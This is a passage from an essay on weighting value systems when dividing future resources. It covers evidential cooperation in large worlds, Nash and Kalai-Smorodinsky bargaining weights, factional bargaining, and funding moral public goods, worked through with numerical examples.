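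On balance, these arguments support guaranteeing small views a much larger share than they would get by headcount, particularly if people fear ending up in a minority. They give less support to equal shares. A floor or a fixed pool seems to fit the arguments better, as long as organisers can keep invented views off the list.

### Weights for cooperation with distant strangers

Writers on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that we can cooperate with distant beings whom we will never contact, have had to weight value systems for a more practical reason. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) explains the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people choose separately between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if they all choose generously, but only $5 if they all choose selfishly.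 If the twenty think alike, one person's generous choice is evidence that the others will be generous too. Oesterheld argues that a very large universe probably contains many civilisations that reason as we do, so we should take their values into account and expect some of them to do the same for us.

Because the civilisations can't negotiate, each must work out the same compromise alone. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise one weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, which express in numbers how much each agent values each outcome. He considers giving every agent's function the same weight. That would be closer to counting agents than to giving each view an equal share, since a value system with a million holders would be counted a million times.

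Oesterheld still finds problems with equal weights. Multiplying someone's utility function by 100 doesn't change what they would choose, but it makes their influence on the sum 100 times larger. Putting everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 fixes the units but can leave some people worse off than if they hadn't taken part. In his example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

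He would rather give everyone the same gain from cooperating, so that all have a reason to join. But he suggests gains should probably be proportional to the resources that holders of each value system invest. Otherwise, someone with very common values has little reason to contribute, especially if she knows others with the same values are already taking part.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as a bargain between types of agent, where a type includes both values and circumstances. He uses weighted Nash bargaining, where each type's exponent is its prior probability, the chance that a random agent is of that type. As with credences, splitting a type into two identical ones divides its exponent between them and leaves the outcome unchanged. Treutlein adds that these weights seem fair, because we would expect a more probable type to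 occupy more of the universe.

Treutlein also criticises a rival method, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained. Suppose three agents divide a surplus of 1, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The method gives half of the surplus to their shared goal and half to the third agent's goal, a result that a supporter of equal shares would welcome. Treutlein says this "seems wrong", because two of the three agents have received only half. Nash bargaining gives their goal two thirds.

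The religious tradition got the same two thirds by sending two negotiators, which looked like a fault because the second represented nobody new. In Treutlein's example, two separate agents share a goal, and he thinks they should count as two. A supporter of equal standing has to say that their goal deserves half no matter how many agents share it.

Parties may also abandon agreements that ignore what each of them contributes. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each without cooperating. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the third can do little for the others, and the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Similarly, if resources start out evenly spread among our thousand people, the tradition and the Kantians own 80% of them. An equal-share agreement would leave these two groups with 50%, so they would do better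 to refuse it.

Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion about rival factions on Earth. A faction won't accept a deal worth less to it than fighting on, so shares tend to follow each side's chance of winning. He acknowledges that this conflicts with common ideas of fairness and democracy but sees no way around it. If the tradition has a linear view and a 60% chance of winning everything, it will refuse a 25% share. Equal shares would need outside enforcement or an agreement made before anyone knows how strong each side will be.

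Tomasik also treats value systems as traders of different sizes. Each egoist is a separate trader, as in the count by preferred use, while utilitarians together form one very large trader. Weighting traders by their power or by how many people hold their values keeps the egoists from taking nearly everything.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden values helping a random civilisation by how much its values overlap with ours on average, counting each civilisation once. If ten civilisations in a hundred share our values completely and the other ninety all hold another set that has nothing in common with ours, the average overlap is 10%. Averaging over the two sets of values instead would give 50%, which would overstate how often our help serves something we care about.

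None of these writers gives each value system the same weight regardless of how many hold it. This is largely because they want either a compromise that agents have reason to join or an estimate of how much good an action does. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal standing can accept their reasoning about incentives and still disagree with the result.

### Paying for what everyone values

Forethought's 2026 essay on moral public goods gives a different argument for spreading resources widely. Moral public goods are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but that nobody wants enough to provide alone. In the essay's example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves. They value a galaxy of happy, flourishing people only a thousandth as much, but they value it wherever it is and whoever provides it. Acting individually,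 everyone chooses the simulations. If all million agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million flourishing ones, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

The deal's benefit grows as more people join. In a second example, people value their own simulations five billion times as much as the shared good. A single ruler spends nothing on the shared good, while ten billion people who coordinate spend 99% of their wealth on it. Each person would still prefer the others to pay, so the essay favours distributing power widely and having governments that can tax.

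When people's favourite goods are personal, this is an argument for giving many people a share, which headcount does directly. Equal shares for views can instead give one person a large share. The woman who founded her own view, for example, controls 20% of the future. If she wants to fill it with copies of herself, a deal with everyone else can at most put five times her own resources into the shared good, so she will refuse unless she values that good at least a fifth as much as her copies.

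Equal shares do better in this argument when people's favourite goods belong to their view. A believer may care about temples whoever builds them, so she compares all the temples the tradition could build with the shared good everyone could fund. Suppose every group values the shared good w times as much as its own project, both values are linear, and a deal requires everyone to contribute everything. A group with a share of s gets s from its own project without the deal and w with it, so it joins only if w is greater than s. The tradition therefore joins only if w is above 0.6 under headcount, whereas all four groups join once w is above 0.25 under equal shares.

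If w is 0.4, equal shares therefore allow everyone to fund the shared good, while headcount doesn't. Under headcount, the tradition might still accept a partial deal. If the other groups contributed their whole 40%, the tradition could contribute up to about 27 of its 60 percentage points without ending up worse off, so the shared good would get about two thirds of all resources. Equal shares help because they prevent any one view from being large enough to do well alone. Dividing the resources among more views would help further if their projects differed, but three sects that want the same temples would weigh the deal as one group.

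Other kinds of preference weaken the case for either division. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, which Forethought says resembles how people behave today, they will spend the same total however organisers divide the resources. If people quickly have enough personal goods, wide distribution can even reduce spending on shared goods, because a single ruler has only one person's wants to satisfy first. If evidential cooperation works, even a single ruler has reason to fund what distant civilisations also value, so the division on Earth matters less.

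Funding shared goods also conflicts with protecting small views. Forethought points out that a democratic government can tax minorities for goods they don't care about while leaving the goods they do care about unfunded. The essay gives the example of large nature preserves in space, which people might coordinate to create but which would have no value by its writers' standards. People who value wild nature would disagree. If a majority could tax their share to fill galaxies with flourishing people, they could lose the untouched galaxies that an equal share was supposed to guarantee them.
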